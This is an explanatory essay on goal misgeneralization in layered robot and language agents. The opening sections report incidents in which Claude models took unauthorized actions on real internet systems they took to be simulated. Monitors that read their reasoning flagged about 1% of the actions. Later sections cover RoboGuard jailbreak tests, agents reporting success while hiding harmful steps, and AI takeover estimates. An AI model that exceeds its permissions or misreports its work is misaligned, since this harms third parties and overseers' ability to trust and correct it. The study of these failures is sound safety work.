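Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so further proof made no difference. It had treated the company as part of the exercise, and its behavior changed when the limits became clear. Under the earlier table's categories, this looks mostly like an unclear task, though a careful agent would have asked who had given permission.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When it was about to commit to publishing the package and saw new evidence of a real system, it wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11% without the evidence. It still went outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without that evidence. When a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, it always abandoned its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same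 thing. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it in 90% of replays when it had just read the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns since.

Neither ignorance nor an unclear task fully explains these results, which look more like the behavior of an agent with the proxy goal "complete the task". But such an agent should also have ignored the outright statement, and Mythos 5 mostly didn't. The research model's results suggest that having no acceptable way to stop also contributed. When the researchers told that model it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone.

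The research model's written reasoning influenced what it did next. In replays that started where it had originally recognized the real company, it backed away only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers inserted a sentence at the start of its reasoning, it always backed away if the sentence said that the situation was real and never did if it said that the internet was simulated. This test resembles overwriting a subgoal to see whether the skill responds. It shows that a mistaken belief in the reasoning can have serious effects even when the model's goal stays the same.

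All these figures should be treated with some caution because the replays began from records that already contained the model's earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it, and because other language models classified most of the results.

### Whether training could have produced the behaviour

Anthropic says that many of its training tasks take place in simulations. Nobody outside the task can be harmed there, so a model that finishes by any available route will usually do as well as one that respects other people's systems. When the model has access to the real internet, the two goals can lead to different behavior. The incidents therefore fit the pattern of goal misgeneralization, with capable agents, a distribution shift and a plausible proxy goal.

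The training records only partly support this explanation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which was true in training. If training had rewarded this behavior, it should have become more common, but it became rarer. The researchers didn't find a single root cause.

A change to the training tasks offers better evidence. Anthropic had built tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model only for accepting this and stopping. These are distinguishing situations because a model that pursues completion at any cost will fail them. Anthropic left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazier, and now considers that a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training a midway version of the model on a wider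 range of such tasks. The model's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

Newer models also misbehaved less often. In simulated exercises where the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when their reasoning correctly described the environment as simulated, so it is hard to predict what they would do on a real network.

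Such incidents can also occur when a model has not been told that it is offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorized actions.

### Checking the action instead of the explanation

The software agents could do almost anything that their commands and stolen credentials allowed, so feasibility was again the only effective check. Anthropic tested whether its monitors, which judge whether conduct is acceptable, would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, which reads the full record afterwards, including the model's reasoning, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it also accepted the repeated statements that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only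 the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

Reading a controller's explanation can thus make an inspector less likely to notice a harmful plan, but removing the explanation isn't always better. The same monitor caught the research model's incident mainly because the model had described the harm it caused, and would probably have missed the incident otherwise. Another monitor, which judges each action before it runs, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests this was because the research model's attack looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which the monitor had instructions to allow.

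## What safety limits inside the skills can and cannot guarantee

Anthropic's monitors had to judge whether each action was acceptable, and they often missed harmful ones. A skill-level constraint relies less on judgement because it is a limit inside the skills that holds whatever the controller asks for, such as a top speed that the navigation skill never exceeds.

### Preconditions, shields and barrier functions

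A precondition is a test that must pass before a skill starts. For example, the hospital robot's placing skill might release a tray only if a flat surface is underneath. Unlike a feasibility check, a safety precondition can reject a call that would succeed.

While a skill is running, a shield checks every action and replaces unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a learning program that controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and up to 1 litre flows out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield stops the program from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow with no outflow could then fill it.

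A program computes a shield by treating the problem as a game against the environment. It finds all the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that lead to such states. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if the modelled environment could then force a violation.

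For continuous movement, engineers often use a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a function h(x) that is zero or positive when the state x is safe and negative when it is unsafe. The robot may use a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, the robot may approach the edge of the safe region, but it must go more slowly the closer it gets, and it may not cross. Suppose h is the distance in metres to a boundary around a patient's bed, and α(h) = 0.25h. The robot may approach at 0.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the boundary, but only at 0.1 metres per second when it is 40 centimetres away.

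If the skill's own command u_nom breaks this rule, the filter substitutes the nearest command that obeys it:

u = argmin_u ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

### Why no sequence of subgoals can break the limit

Let S be a set of safe states. For each state s in S, let A(s) be the actions that are certain to keep the robot in S for the next step. Assume that the robot starts in S, that A(s) always contains at least one action, and that every skill takes only actions from A(s), whatever its subgoal. The robot then never leaves S, which follows by induction:

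1. The robot is in S at step 0.
2. If it is in S at step t, the skill that is running takes an action from A(s_t), so the robot is still in S at step t + 1.
3. The robot is therefore in S at every step.

This proof does not use the subgoal z, so the result holds whether the controller has the intended goal, has a proxy goal, or is under an attacker's control.

The skills do have to share the same S. Suppose the navigation skill is safe only when the robot's arm is folded, but the placing skill sometimes finishes with the arm extended. Each skill may be safe by its own standard, yet a controller that calls navigation right after placing can cause an accident.

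A small chance of error at each step also weakens the guarantee over time. If the robot has at most an ε chance of leaving S at each step, given that it has been safe so far, its chance of staying in S for T steps is at least (1 − ε)^T. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and ten steps a second, that lower bound falls to about 37% after about 17 minutes.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof needs a correct model of what each action can lead to. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates this model automatically from a grid world and computes the shield once, before training. There is no such ready-made model for a hospital, and engineers building one might forget that the robot takes longer to stop on a wet floor.

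Every safe state must also have at least one safe action. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) warns that an action can break no rule now and still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second needs 1.5²/2, or about 1.1 metres, to stop. If it is heading for a patient 1 metre away, braking can no longer prevent a collision, so S must exclude this state even though the robot hasn't hit anybody yet.

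Finally, the robot has to sense its surroundings accurately, and *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can go wrong. Its system, AEGIS, adds a control barrier function to the robot model π0.5. A vision-language model names the most important obstacle, a detector locates it, and a program fits one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the robot's gripper. The researchers prove that the gripper and the obstacle can't collide if the ellipsoids really enclose them.

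In 1,600 simulated episodes, AEGIS raised the share without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%, but the robot still hit something in almost a third of episodes. The researchers attribute these collisions mainly to perception, because the system sometimes chose the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or made the ellipsoid too small. The proof also covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit things. *Physical AI* adds that a filter needs a fallback for when its calculation finds no acceptable command.

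### A safe trip to the wrong room

Suppose the hospital robot has a speed limit and a collision filter that both work perfectly. Its controller, which has the proxy goal, sends it to the end of the corridor. The robot drives there at a sensible speed, gives way to a trolley, touches nobody and leaves a tray of opioids on a table in the waiting room. It stays in S throughout, because its designers defined S by speed and distance. Three kinds of harm can occur in this way without violating a constraint.

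Some harms depend on context that isn't available to the skill. A placing skill that searches for a flat surface at a suitable height will accept the waiting-room table as readily as the station's counter. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, point out that a filter for physical safety can't detect when handing somebody a knife is dangerous. They recommend a separate check on the robot's plans. The same problem arose in DESPITE, where the danger of putting down a knife depended on whether a child was nearby. *EnvTrap* (2026) found that robots often repeated actions that had worked in a safe layout after the layout changed and those actions became hazardous.

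Other harms arise only from a sequence of permitted steps. The hospital robot is allowed to deliver a dose of a painkiller, but two doses to the same patient within an hour could be an overdose. If the state includes the doses each patient has received, designers can exclude overdoses from S, and the induction proof applies again. The water-tank shield similarly tracks how long the valve has held its setting. However, designers must foresee a dangerous combination to exclude it this way.

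Software agents have no separate skills, but they provide some evidence of how common such sequences are. *SABER* (2026) tested language models as coding agents and measured how often harm came from a series of individually plausible actions. The rate averaged 21.0% and ranged from 5.7% to 37.6% across models. In *SEAM* (2026), agents worked through a series of screens that were harmless separately but harmful in combination. The agents carried out the harmful step during the task, although they blocked it when asked about the same screens. Reasoning models often wrote down the conflict, then reported success without mentioning it.

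The third kind is a harm of omission, such as medicine that never arrives. Ames and colleagues distinguish safety, which requires that bad things don't happen, from liveness, which requires that good things eventually do. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) recounts Schneider's result that a monitor that can only stop a system can enforce only safety properties. Medicine that hasn't arrived yet may still arrive, so the monitor never detects a definite violation, and stopping the robot would only ensure that the patient goes without. Monitors that can edit a system's actions can enforce some liveness properties. Safety properties are also easier to combine, because designers can run several monitors together. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) notes that this doesn't work for more general properties.

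A deadline lets a constraint exclude the omission. If the medicine must arrive within 30 minutes, S can contain only states from which the robot can still deliver it in time. As the deadline approaches, A(s) shrinks until the only permitted action is to head for the station. The skills then determine the destination, which the controller was supposed to choose.

### Checking a language model's plans

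Several systems constrain robots that take their subgoals from a language model. Some check each call at the interface, which has much the same effect as giving every skill a precondition.

An early example is the "safety chip" that *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) added to a GPT-4 planner. People write rules in English, such as "don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge". A language model translates them into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and experts check the translation. During the task, a program tracks the sequence of actions and rejects any that would break a rule. The planner then receives an explanation and tries again.

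The researchers tested 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. When the rules were only in the prompt, the planner obeyed them in 54% to 62% of runs. With the safety chip, it obeyed them in 84% to 94% of runs when the translations were unchecked, and in all runs when experts had checked them. The checked version still completed 98% of the tasks. On a real Spot robot with up to ten rules per task, the robot obeyed all the rules every time with the safety chip, and 34% of the time with the rules only in the prompt.

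The test's design helps explain the perfect scores. The simulator supplied the true state of every object, and the researchers measured violations against the same rules that the program enforced, so the test couldn't detect harms that no rule covered. The results for unchecked translations are more informative because they show how often the rules can be wrong. Mistranslated rules also blocked useful work, and in one set of tasks the completion rate fell from 98% to 76%.

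Some of the rules prohibited omissions. For example, the robot had to close the fridge if it had ever opened it. The program enforced these rules by blocking the planner from finishing and explaining why, and the planner usually added the missing step. If a planner ignored the explanation, the fridge would stay open.

### Inferring the rules from the scene

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which needs only general rules, not a complete list. Its designers gave it three: to respect privacy, to avoid physically harming anyone and to stay out of potentially hazardous areas. A second language model, which never sees the user's instructions, reads the robot's map and turns the rules into specific restrictions, such as a ban on entering a particular region. A program then checks the planner's proposed plan against the restrictions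 and replaces the plan if it breaks any. The researchers prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the restrictions, whatever the planner proposed.

Tests of RoboGuard used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model ignore its safety training. The prompts asked for seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. This tests the central claim about skill-level constraints quite directly, because a jailbroken planner is a competent controller with a wrong goal, although its goal comes from an attacker rather than from training. RoboGuard cut the strongest attack's success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all the safe tasks. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time.

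The remaining failures came from missing or wrong restrictions. In some trials, for example, the second model had to infer that a hammer could be a weapon. Writing out its reasoning helped considerably. Without that step, the attack rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. It restricted the robot from approaching people only after the robot had added a person to the map.

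*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a later system that infers restrictions directly from camera images. For instance, a vision-language model might classify the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe. The system marks that area on a grid, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out of it.

The researchers tested it in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half the trials, the robot's destination would have led it somewhere unsafe, such as past a line of traffic cones or too close to a forklift. All four versions in the table enforced their restrictions in the same way, and each percentage comes from 30 trials.

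| Source of the restrictions | Prevented the unsafe trip | Completed the safe trip |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle positions only | 0% | 100% |
| Rules that a language model wrote in advance | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Correct rules supplied by the researchers | 96.6% | 100% |

Ordinary obstacle avoidance prevented none of the unsafe trips, even though it worked as designed. Enforcement caused none of the failures in any version. CORE sometimes recognized a hazard too late, which the speed of its vision-language model may explain. In a separate test, the model took an average of 4.1 seconds per image, and a robot moving at half a metre per second travels about 2 metres in that time. On a real Spot robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of both safe and unsafe tasks, and most of the failures were errors in locating objects or areas. CORE's guarantee allows for imperfect perception, but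 it is only that at least 90% of trips will be safe, and it holds only if the researchers' estimate of how often the model detects hazards is right.

CORE would probably still let the hospital robot into the waiting room. It restricts where the robot may go, and entering the waiting room is harmful only if the robot leaves medicines there.

Hazards can also be out of view. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that sees a power strip beside a plant, looks away to fetch water and then waters the plant. The paper's system, SafeMem, remembers objects and their relationships, and a language model uses this memory to check each action. In simulated household tasks with a single moving camera, SafeMem completed 59% safely, compared with 21% for the same system without the memory and 0% to 17% for other planners.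 These are averages over four types of hazard, and the scores suggest that each type had only a few tasks.

### What tighter limits cost

A stricter constraint can prevent more harm, but it will usually block some useful actions too. Suppose the placing skill may release medicines only on a counter that it recognizes as the nurses' station. Let c be the share of wrong deliveries it blocks and f the share of correct ones it blocks by mistake. Each blocked delivery becomes a failed trip. With B, W and F as before, the constraint is worth having if

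qc(W − F) > (1 − q)f(B + F)

With c at 100%, f at 5%, and B and F at 10 and 2 minutes, whether the constraint is worthwhile depends mainly on q. If the controller is wrong in 80% of deliveries, the constraint is worthwhile once a wrong delivery wastes a little over 2 minutes. At 1%, a wrong delivery has to waste more than about an hour. A hospital might therefore want the constraint when the robot delivers opioids but not when it delivers sandwiches.

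Limits can also make a skill less competent. AEGIS raised the overall share of completed tasks from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked over obstacles that then got in its way. But on long tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues noticed that avoiding an obstacle could cause a distribution shift by moving the arm into positions that were rare in π0.5's training, and π0.5 couldn't always recover from them.

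*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tried to solve this by guiding the arm around the obstacle and back to its original path. In its tests, AEGIS completed 47.19% of tasks without a collision, and the added guidance raised this to 49.69%. With only 10 episodes per task, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. A more promising approach is to apply the constraint while the model is generating its movements. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports that this avoided collisions in 82.81% of episodes on the same benchmark and completed 81.62% of tasks.

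A strict check can also stop a robot altogether if the planner keeps proposing actions that the check rejects. SafeMem avoids this deadlock by making the planner replan after a warning only with probability η. Any value below 1 lets the robot continue, but the check is then no longer a strict constraint, because the robot may carry out an action that the check has rejected.

### When the skill has to recognize the right destination

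The rule about the nurses' station would stop the delivery to the waiting room only if the placing skill can recognize a station. Recognizing a station was part of the controller's task, and the skill can get it wrong for the same reasons. If the skill learned from the original wards, it may accept whichever counter or table is in the last room.

The value of the constraint depends on whether the two layers make the same mistakes. Suppose the controller requests the waiting room in 80% of deliveries, and the placing skill mistakes the waiting room for the station 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, the constraint allows a wrong delivery in only 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%, of cases. If both layers have learned the same proxy, it allows all 80%. The shared proxy would also cause new failures after engineers corrected the controller, because the skill would not put the medicines down at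 a station halfway along the corridor.

RoboGuard's second model is partly independent of the planner because an attacker's prompt never reaches it. But both models were GPT-4o in the experiments, so they could easily have missed the same dangers.

Designers can reduce this risk by basing the constraint on something the skill doesn't have to learn. For example, the medicine compartment could have a lock that opens only near an electronic tag on the station's counter. The lock would work in any ward, whatever the robot had learned about stations, as long as someone moved the tag when the station moved.

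## Whether a layered design makes the failure easier or harder to prevent

The tagged lock would keep the opioids out of the waiting room, but the robot would still drive there. To change that, its designers have to give the controller the right goal from the start, or notice the wrong one and correct it. Splitting the agent into two layers could make this easier or harder.

### Goals written in words

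The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that some layered designs make goal misgeneralization much easier to prevent. They define a language agent as a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans in text files. The model reads the goals and beliefs and writes a plan, which the program carries out. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each character has a written backstory and a growing file of memories. One character started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking the others for votes.

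They expect language agents to struggle with tasks that require practice and suggest adding modules that learn narrow abilities by reinforcement learning. The result would be a two-layer agent, with a language model as its controller and the modules as its skills.

Their argument depends on four premises:

1. People state the goal in words, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from rewards.
2. The agent stores its goals and plans as text that people can read.
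3. The stored text determines what the agent does.
4. The language model interprets the text sensibly in new situations.

According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, one way a correct reward can teach a wrong goal is that rewarding an end also rewards any reliable means to it. In a grid game built by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. After training among many monsters, it kept collecting shields when there were no monsters. Similarly, an agent trained to open chests collected keys it had no use for. A language agent given the written goal of opening chests, and told that keys open them, would collect only as many keys as it needed.

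A reward also can't separate features that always occur together. The maze agent that learned to reach a yellow diagonal line got the same reward whether it followed the colour or the shape. Designers can tell a language agent which feature matters, even if it has only encountered the two together.

This would help the hospital robot. The instruction "Deliver the medicines to the nurses' station" distinguishes the station from the end of the corridor, even if the station is at the end of the corridor in every training ward. The distinction comes from the language model's earlier training, which included many descriptions of nurses' stations in other places.

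Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate how much they think this matters with Carlsmith's estimates of the chance that advanced AI escapes human control with catastrophic results. Carlsmith estimates a 40% chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, a 65% chance that some systems then seek power, a 40% chance that this permanently disempowers humanity, and a 95% chance that the result is an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give about 10%. If using language agents cuts the first and third probabilities to a tenth and halves the second, the total falls to 0.05%. With milder reductions, it is 1.9%.

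The reductions are assumptions, but they help show what each premise contributes. The third number falls because people can read the plans and stop a dangerous agent. If written goals did not make agents safer but people could still read the plans, only the third number would fall, and the total would be about 1%.

### Whether the model understands the goal

With a written goal g, the controller's policy becomes π_H(z | φ(s), g). The designers choose g, but training determines how the controller responds to it, so the controller can misgeneralize in how it interprets g. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite InstructGPT's advice on stealing as an example of goal misgeneralization in a language model. If that model had learned to give informative answers regardless of harm, putting it inside a program with a file of goals wouldn't have removed the tendency.

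A clear instruction can have little effect, as when the robot policies fetched a familiar object after being told to fetch another. But those policies learned from narrow data, and a large language model has been trained on the same words in far more contexts. In an informal test of the key-and-chest example, a reader of the argument found that GPT-4 planned to take only two keys, as long as the prompt explained that any key would open any chest but would work only once. This supports premise 4 when the prompt fully describes the situation. It doesn't show what the model would do after training on many mazes in which taking every key led to more reward.

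Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a harder case, in which a language agent controls a seabed-mining submarine that is out of contact with people. The agent finds an unknown, apparently intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They accept that there is a "real danger" that the agent would keep mining, and that this could count as goal misgeneralization. They reply that a person might do the same, that designers could add automatic checks, and that the agent would probably still write down its reasons. But the comparison with a person doesn't show whether a language agent is safer than a single network trained on rewards, and nobody would be there to read the agent's reasons.

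When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one reader asked what would happen if the world changed and the model lacked a concept it needed. The reader thought it would take too long for people to invent the concept, write about it and retrain the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that new concepts appear slowly enough for developers to keep up, and that keeping the model informed of new facts was the harder problem. But until the model is updated, the agent will apply old words to new circumstances, which is when a proxy goal is most likely to matter. The reader also asked about attacks on the underlying model, and they agreed that security was important but thought it mattered equally for other kinds of agent.

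Another proposal is to run ten copies of the model and act only if all ten recommend the same plan. Like repeated sampling, this would filter out scattered mistakes but not a proxy goal that all the copies share. A further proposal, to have a different model grade each plan for danger, is more promising because the two models may have learned different proxies.

### Whether the stored text controls the agent

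Another objection was that English text needn't mean what it appears to mean. A program could store the opposite of every task and reverse it before acting. The reply was that anyone who knows how an agent works can translate its stored text, so the text doesn't need to have its ordinary meaning.

This is a good answer when the reversal is in the program's code. But joint training can produce the same reversal inside a network, as it did in the game where "push red" came to mean blue, and reading the code would not reveal it.

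The language model might also have goals of its own and write harmless-looking plans that serve those goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this would be very difficult. The model receives no information that its answers control an agent, and its weights don't change while the agent is running. It could carry out a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

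Readers disputed each point. They argued that a capable model could probably recognize its role from the prompt, especially if the prompt listed its own failed attempts, and that it might not need notes if it would reach the same plan each time. They also expected developers to want to train the model on agent tasks, which would teach it about its role. The authors replied that such a model would be a different kind of system, and that they were claiming only that some ways of building language agents are safer. One critic was willing to accept this but doubted that developers would choose those ways.

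By late 2026, the critic's doubt looks justified. The Claude models in the security incidents had trained on agent tasks and had instructions to act, so the argument that a model doesn't know it is controlling an agent no longer applies to many of the agents in use. People can still read what those agents write, but a proxy goal can cause failures even when it is in plain view. A controller that writes "take the tray to the last room" will still send medicines to the wrong place if nobody checks.

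Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss a problem raised by an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model argued for an answer hinted at in the prompt without mentioning the hint. They reply that designers wouldn't put such hints in an agent's prompts, and that GPT-4 resisted similar hints when they tested it. But an agent at work will often receive false information by accident. The false statement about internet access in the security incidents, which nobody had planned as a hint, may have had a similar effect.

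### Replacing the controller alone

Layered agents have a practical advantage that doesn't depend on language. If the controller is at fault, engineers can retrain or replace it and keep the skills. *On the Benefits of Pixel-Based Hierarchical Policies for Task Generalization* (Cristea-Platon, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) measured how much training this saves. It compared Director, a two-layer agent whose controller chooses a new subgoal every eight steps, with DreamerV3, an otherwise similar single-layer agent. Both agents learned to walk a simulated four-legged robot to a green ball in a square box, then trained to find the ball in an S-shaped maze.

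| What the researchers trained | Steps needed to solve the maze |
|---|---|
| Two-layer agent, only the controller and the world model | 220,000 |
| Two-layer agent, also the network that turns the controller's choices into subgoals | 430,000 |
| Two-layer agent, everything | 960,000 |
| Single-layer agent, everything | 660,000 |
| Two-layer agent, from scratch | 1,920,000 |
| Single-layer agent, from scratch | 1,560,000 |

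Retraining the controller and world model took a third as many steps as retraining the single-layer agent. Retraining the whole two-layer agent took more steps than retraining the single-layer one, so the saving came from leaving the skill and the interface unchanged. The controller wasn't entirely separate from the rest of the agent, because the world model, which turns camera images into the compact description that both layers use, also had to learn about corners and new wall colours.

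Keeping the skills fixed also means that earlier neutrality tests and safety guarantees still apply to them, whereas retraining a single network could change any of its behaviour. The engineers would need new tests only for subgoals that the old controller never requested, such as the halfway room.

But retraining corrects a wrong goal only if the training data include situations where the wrong goal and the intended one call for different behavior. Cristea-Platon and colleagues retrained their agents in the maze where they wanted the agents to succeed. If the hospital retrained its controller in the original wards, the controller could easily learn the same proxy goal again. With a language-model controller, an engineer might be able to edit the written goal instead, for example by adding "wherever it is in the ward". This needs no training, but it works only if the wording was the problem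 and the controller responds to the change.

### One set of skills for any goal

Skills that work under a new controller will also work under a bad one. The philosopher Inchul Yum objected in 2024 that language agents would be easier for malicious people to use because they do what people ask. In his reply, *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agreed that there may be a trade-off but argued that the right comparison is with what would happen without such agents. Many of the harms Yum listed, such as wider surveillance, could happen anyway, and the list left out the catastrophe that language agents are supposed to make less likely.

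The same comparison applies to proxy goals. General skills make matters worse only to the extent that they complete wrong tasks that a less capable agent would have failed. The difference can be large, as with the hospital robot. A layered design makes it easy to upgrade skills separately, so the hospital can install a better door skill without changing the controller. Engineers may then see no reason to retest the controller, even though its mistakes have become more harmful.

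Joint training can also undo the separation between the layers. Cristea-Platon and colleagues point out that a two-layer agent becomes effectively flat if its controller sets a new subgoal at every step, or sets one subgoal for the whole task. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both layers together, the result was usually close to the second case, in which the skill has to work out the entire solution. If the hospital robot's only subgoal were "complete the delivery", someone reading the log could not tell where it was going.

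Designers can prevent some of this by deciding in advance what counts as a subgoal. Skipper, the planning agent with the target evaluator, gives its skill a specific state to reach. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, this avoids option collapse, in which learned options stop dividing the task usefully. However, Skipper then has to learn to generate good target states.

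### Better goals or only better capabilities

Layered agents have often done better than flat ones in unfamiliar environments. This could be because they learn better goals or because they are more capable.

*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) compares a hierarchical agent and a flat agent that had the same goal but differed in capability. In a medium-sized maze, the hierarchical agent reached the goal with 5 planning decisions, each covering many moves, while the flat agent took 839 steps. In a large maze, the hierarchical agent needed 6 decisions, while the flat agent couldn't plan far enough ahead and hadn't arrived after 20,000 steps. As in HIQL's mazes, differences in value were tiny far from the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and about 150 transitions to the goal, a reward of 100 was worth about 0.05 at the start.

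In this example, an inspector would have 5 decisions to read instead of 839 steps, but a controller that had to learn its goal from experience would have only 5 choices per trip to learn from.

Cristea-Platon and colleagues provide evidence more relevant to goals. In one experiment, they trained two-legged robots to walk at target speeds between 1 and 3, then tested them at target speeds from 0 to 8. The two-layer agent matched the unfamiliar speeds better than the flat agent did. The flat agent might have been unable to run, or it might have learned to walk at a moderate speed whatever the target. The researchers scored how closely each agent matched the target, and that score can't distinguish between these explanations.

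The green-ball experiment was more revealing. During training, the agent received its reward as an input, and this reward depended on how close it was to the ball. The agent could therefore have learned to move wherever the reward rose instead of looking for the ball. In the tests, the researchers replaced this signal with a constant penalty that stopped only when the robot touched the ball.

| Test | Flat agent | Two-layer agent |
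|---|---|---|
| Same box as in training | 12 balls per episode | 29.5 balls per episode |
| Larger box | 3 balls per episode | 14 balls per episode |
| L-shaped maze | 90% success | 100% success |
| S-shaped maze | 0% success | 60% success |

The two agents did about equally well in the original box during training, so the large difference between them in that box without the signal suggests that the flat agent relied on the signal more. The researchers offer the same explanation. If they are right, the layered design reduced the agent's dependence on a proxy.

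However, a constant signal doesn't favour any location, so an agent that followed it would look much like an incapable one. A better test would make the signal rise towards a red ball and count how often each agent went to the red ball and the green one. The agents also differed in more than their layers; for instance, the flat agent repeated each action twice. Some of the two-layer agent's advantage may have come from these other differences, because it did better whatever the interval between subgoals, including short intervals that should have made it more like a flat agent.

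Results for Skipper are less favourable to layers in general. Zhao, Alver and colleagues (2023) introduced Skipper in *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and found that it generalized better than some other hierarchical planners. Zhao's later thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes experiments in which agents had to cross a grid with lava in it. Each agent trained on 50 grids where each cell had a 40% chance of containing lava, and was then tested on new grids where the chance ranged from 25% to 55%.

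Skipper did better on the new grids than a flat agent with the same basic network, but Director, the two-layer agent that had done well at finding green balls, did badly. The flat agent performed about as well as Skipper when every training episode used a new grid, which suggests that enough variety in training can make up for having no layers.

Two other comparisons help explain Skipper's success. When Zhao removed the mechanism that makes the agent focus on the relevant parts of the scene, it generalized much less well. When he made the controller always request the final destination, the agent learned more slowly but later caught up. In these grids, then, intermediate subgoals mainly sped up learning. Much of the better generalization may have come from the focusing mechanism, which a flat agent could also use.

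Skipper also had little opportunity to learn a wrong goal in the experiments, because the program always kept the true goal among its possible targets. Correcting both layers with computed solutions made it succeed every time, so its failures came from inaccurate plans and an imperfect skill.

The thesis also proves a limit on how far the controller's estimate of a plan's value can be from the true value. If each estimated reward between targets is wrong by at most ε_v, as a share of the largest possible value v_max, and each estimated discount by at most ε_γ, the total error is at most about

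ε_v v_max / (1 − γ) + ε_γ v_max / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.95, ε_v = 0.001 and ε_γ = 0.0001, the bound is 6% of v_max. It applies only if the estimates are accurate in the environment where the agent is working. A controller that has learned to expect its reward at the end of the corridor has inaccurate estimates in the new ward, so the bound does not protect against a proxy goal.

No published experiment appears to compare flat and layered agents directly on goal misgeneralization. Such a comparison would need the measurements that Abdel Sadek and colleagues made. They scored their agents on the intended goal and the proxy in levels that distinguish the two, and checked that the agents performed capably in ordinary levels. The table shows how a layered agent's scores would compare with a flat agent's under three explanations.

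| Explanation | Ordinary levels | Intended goal in distinguishing levels | Proxy goal in distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layered agent has a better goal and similar capabilities | Similar | Higher | Lower |
| Both have the proxy goal, and the layered agent is more capable | Higher | Similar | Higher |
| Both have the intended goal, and the layered agent is more capable | Higher | Higher | Similar |

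A researcher who measured only success on the intended goal couldn't tell the first explanation from the third. Repeating the comparison while varying the share of distinguishing levels in training would also show whether a layered agent needs fewer of them to learn the intended goal.

### When each side is right

The case for layers is strongest when the controller gets its goal from words whose meaning it learned in varied circumstances, and when the skills don't favor any particular goal and stay fixed while the controller learns. The hospital's designers can then name the nurses' station as the goal, even though it was always at the end of the corridor in training. If the controller still chooses wrongly, they can correct it without reteaching the robot to open doors, provided they have wards to train it in where the station is somewhere else.

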